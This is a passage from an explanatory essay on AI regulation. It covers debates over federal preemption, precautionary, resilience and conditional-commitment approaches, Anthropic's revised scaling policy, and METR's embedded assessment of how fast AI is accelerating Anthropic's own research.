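Supporters of regulation also disagree about state AI laws for tactical reasons. In October 2025 the commentators Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged safety advocates to accept preemption, a federal law that stops states from regulating AI themselves, in return for federal rules on the most advanced models. They wanted advocates to act before worries about children and jobs crowded out their own, even if they lost their allies. Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that voters already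 supported the advocates, and that abandoning allies would leave them without friends in the next fight. He would have given up only the states' power over frontier safety. All three wanted federal rules, so their dispute was about bargaining strength rather than the danger of AI.

### Acting without agreement on the odds

Legislators can't wait for everyone to agree on the probability of extinction. They could choose precaution, resilience or conditional commitments, which are different ways of trying to make policy without settling that probability.

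Under a precautionary approach, developers must wait until they can show that a system is safe. The 2025 superintelligence statement is an example, and its ban would never end if scientists never agreed that superintelligence could be built safely. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent might accept that, but someone who puts it at 0.1 percent would see a permanent ban on a useful technology. Precaution therefore works best where people already agree that the danger is large.

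In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades rather than suddenly, and that governments should build resilience to many kinds of shock instead of trying to prevent one in particular. Resilience includes patching software, keeping backups and making companies report accidents. These measures help whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or a swarm of AI agents, so people with very different estimates of extinction risk can support them. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, because a failure at one of them would then do more damage.

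NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its own AI to find more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal networks.

Resilience can't help people recover from a disaster that kills everyone, so it depends on survivable disasters coming first. Barnett and colleagues expect this to happen, while Yudkowsky doubts it. Choosing resilience over precaution therefore still depends on a forecast of the order in which disasters will come.

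People who disagree about whether AI will develop a dangerous capability can still agree to a conditional commitment, which takes effect only if that capability appears. Suppose a company promises to pause development if its AI passes a certain test of dangerous ability within two years, and a pause would cost it $10 billion. A sceptic who sees a 2 percent chance of that happening expects the promise to cost $200 million, which may be a fair price for calming the public. A colleague who sees a 50 percent chance expects it to cost $5 billion, but considers that small compared with the danger.

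The difficulty comes when the capability appears, because the sceptic's expected cost then rises from $200 million to the full $10 billion, and the company that made the promise usually also decides whether to keep it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

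A respectable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and the rest continue, the least careful may end up in front. But the new condition fails when people need it most, which is when several companies are within a few months of one another. None of them then has a significant lead, so if all of them adopted this rule, none would ever pause. Anthropic's six-week delay in November shows that a company may do more than its promises require, but the delay depended entirely on the company's own judgment.

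Vague conditions are also a problem. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In November Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own view of where it stood.

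A law could make such conditions harder to escape. Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. The length of the wait matters because models now follow one another quickly. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. With a 90-day wait, the company could not have used the July model to improve its successors until it had finished, or nearly finished, training the other two, whereas a 14-day wait would have let it start in August at the latest.

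### When decisive evidence may come too late

Many opponents of early regulation say that policy should be evidence-based, meaning that governments should regulate a danger only after someone has shown that it exists. Waiting protects people from needless rules. For example, the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and people now use much more powerful systems every day. If governments had written that threshold into law, they might still be debating how to change it.

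The reply is that AI moves faster than governments. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He notes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the code at the major AI companies.

A demand for evidence can also be a way of stalling. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, recalls that tobacco companies called for more research to put off regulation. The paper argues that the first AI rules should be ones that produce evidence, for example by making companies report what they are building.

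Whether waiting is safe depends on two lengths of time. One is the warning time, W, between decisive evidence of a danger and the disaster itself. The other is the response time, R, which a government needs to pass a law and enforce it. Waiting for the evidence works only if

W > R.

A government can wait for evidence of danger before regulating AI only if the evidence comes early enough to pass a law. If a law takes 18 months, three years' warning is enough, but with six months' warning the law comes a year late. Nobody can measure the warning time in advance, but people who expect AI to improve gradually tend to assume it will be long, while those who expect AI to improve itself suddenly tend to assume it will be short.

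Even without that knowledge, governments can improve their chances of acting in time. They can shorten their response time (R) by passing a law now that takes effect only when an AI system reaches a specified capability, and they can lengthen their warning time (W) by looking harder for early signs. Both steps appeal to people who want evidence first, provided they trust whoever collects it.

### Evaluators inside the company

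AI companies hold most of the relevant evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to its internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Under the terms reported in UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR may publish its conclusions without permission. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models are built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

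Security professionals disagreed about how much Anthropic would achieve by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but Krell replied that a bank gets whole teams of inspectors. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Mowshowitz doubts that the evaluators have received the same access as employees, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

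METR's report of 5 November gives some idea of what such work can establish, although it came from an earlier, separate arrangement that let Anthropic redact anything not already public. METR staff studied the company's internal data and interviewed its employees from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

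Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that the use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, instead of doubling. If so, a waiting period on the use of new models would address the main cause of the acceleration.

Few outsiders can check this. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, includes METR's admission that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and METR's staff disagreed about it. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal. In the spring, METR also used private evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated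 R&D" section* (2026), about an earlier Anthropic risk report, but Anthropic requested no specific redactions.

There are reasons to take METR's assessment seriously. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It was willing to embarrass its host, Anthropic, by concluding that the company's public August risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding is less likely to come from wishful thinking. METR also treated employees' claims of working 12 times faster as very weak evidence, because they came from casual polls and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

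Agreeing on a figure would not settle whether to slow down. Pessimists would take it as a sign that AI is already speeding up its own development, while accelerationists would take it as a sign that cures will arrive sooner. Evaluators can help more with the question of whether rivals would keep to a slowdown, because rivals are more likely to do so if someone can catch them breaking the agreement. But the November report covers only Anthropic, and assurances from an American nonprofit are unlikely to satisfy the Chinese government.

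McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drove the speedup would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He acknowledged that the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. He may still be right about the roadmap, in which case the evidence most likely to convince outsiders is also the most dangerous to publish.

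Letting people with opposing views read the same unredacted files could help avoid this problem. If an evaluator trusted by accelerationists and one trusted by pessimists both confirmed the figure, the public would not have to choose which to believe. So far, Anthropic has given its highest level of access only to METR.
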